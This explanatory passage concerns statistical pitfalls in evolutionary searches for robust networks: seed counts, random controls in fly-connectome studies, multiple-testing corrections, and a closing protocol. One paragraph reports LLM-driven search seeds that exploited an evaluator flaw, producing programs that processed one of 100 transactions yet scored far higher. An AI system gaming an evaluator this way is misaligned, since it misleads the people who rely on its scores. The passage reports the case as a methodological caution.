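Even with many runs, the answer can depend on whether researchers compare average or best results. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) studied this in searches where a language model proposes changes to computer programs. The researchers ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 seeds per method and 200 iterations per seed, and calculated the expected best score for every smaller number of seeds and iterations.

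On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, the EvoX method came last with one seed and first with 40. OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. With more runs, a method with a lower average can overtake another if its results vary more. Suppose one method averages 40% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point, and another averages 39% with a standard deviation of 2. The best of 40 runs will be about 42.2% for the first and 43.3% for the second. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things, so a study should report the number of runs behind its best result.

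More seeds also gave the searches more chances to exploit a flaw in the scoring. On a scheduling task, two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds produced programs that handled only one of 100 transactions. The evaluator didn't check for missing transactions, so one of these programs received more than four times any earlier score. A network that defeats FGSM through gradient masking likewise scores well because of a flaw in the test, and averaging over seeds would not correct that.

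### What a random control has to preserve

Two recent studies of the fruit fly's connectome, the map of connections between its neurons, show that random controls can also mislead. Both studies tried to isolate the effect of a network's wiring, which a study of evolved architectures must also do, though neither tested adversarial robustness.

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect the direction of movement. After five training steps, the network with the fly's wiring had an error of 0.514, compared with 0.698 for a randomly wired network with the same number of connections. But both networks started from weights that earlier training had fitted to the fly's wiring. When both started from the same random initialisation, the difference in error disappeared.

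The fly's wiring still produced slightly less neural activity. This advantage also vanished when Dhiman used a stricter control that gave each neuron as many incoming and outgoing connections as in the fly. That control may be too similar to the fly's wiring, because Dhiman's 250,000 swaps could have changed at most about a third of the 1.5 million connections. The comparison also covered only the first ten training steps, so the wiring could still matter later.

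*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) reports the opposite error. Park evolved simulated foraging animals, some with a simplified fly connectome and others with randomised versions of it. After 550 generations, the randomised brains were ahead by about 0.2 fitness units. Randomising had connected about 10.6% of the output from smell neurons directly to neurons that control movement, compared with 0.012% in the fly. In new controls that kept the connections at the sensory-motor boundary and randomised only the interior, the average lead shrank to between zero and 0.07.

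Park then tested the explanation directly by adding the shortcuts to the fly's wiring. This raised its fitness by 0.44, with a gain in all ten seeds. In a further experiment, rewiring the same boundary without creating shortcuts left fitness almost unchanged, which is strong evidence that the shortcuts caused the advantage. The experiments also show the value of more seeds. In one of four environments, a new control had a statistically significant lead of 0.26 after ten seeds, but the lead did not recur in ten further seeds.

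A random control could differ from an evolved image classifier in size, depth or the number of averaging blocks. If the evolved network has more averaging blocks and responds less to adversarial patterns, a control with the same number of them would show whether their arrangement matters or only their number.

### From scores to mechanisms

Claims about mechanisms need the same statistics. Measuring a champion's features on 10,000 images describes that network precisely, but it is still a sample of one for any claim about what evolution does. If the winner of a single search has suppressed a fragile feature, we can say with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of such searches would end this way. If the winners of five independent searches all show suppression, the lower limit rises to 55%, and with ten it is 74%.

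Examining more networks from one population helps much less, because they are relatives. If an early ancestor happened to repurpose a channel, its descendants may all have inherited the change, even if it did nothing for robustness. For n networks whose measurements have an average correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty related networks with a correlation of 0.9 provide only about as much evidence as 1.1 independent networks. Park's populations had 512 agents each, but the statistical tests averaged each seed's results across environments and counted each seed as one observation. The five NERO-Net searches are more independent than members of one population, but they all started from the same architecture, so they can't show what evolution would do from a different one.

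Testing many features creates another selection problem. Elimadi used a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features for GPT-2. If no feature had changed, testing that many at the 5% level would still give about 614 false positives. If the tests were also independent, the largest apparent change would be about 3.9 standard errors.

Holm's method, which Park used for a small number of comparisons, limits the chance of even one false positive. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest of m values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For 12,288 features, the first threshold is about 0.000004.

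Ten searches can't meet that threshold with a rank test like Park's. If all ten pairs of networks differ in the same direction, the p-value is still 2/2¹⁰, about 0.002. That is low enough for 25 tests, but 12,288 tests would require at least 19 pairs. A better plan is to use some of the searches to choose a few promising features and test only those in the remaining searches.

### A short protocol

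1. Choose the attack, its budget, the main measurement and the smallest difference of interest before the search begins.
2. Score candidates with the strongest affordable attack, then test the winners with AutoAttack and an attack designed for them.
3. Give random search and local search the same candidates to choose from and the same computing time. Add a control that matches any structural property that could explain the result.
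4. Repeat each complete search from an independent start. Estimate s from a pilot study and use 16(s/d)² to choose the number of repeats.
5. Retrain every winner from new seeds, test it on unused images, and report the average, the spread and the number of candidates tried.
6. Use some searches to choose a few features and the rest to test them. Count each search once and correct for the number of tests.
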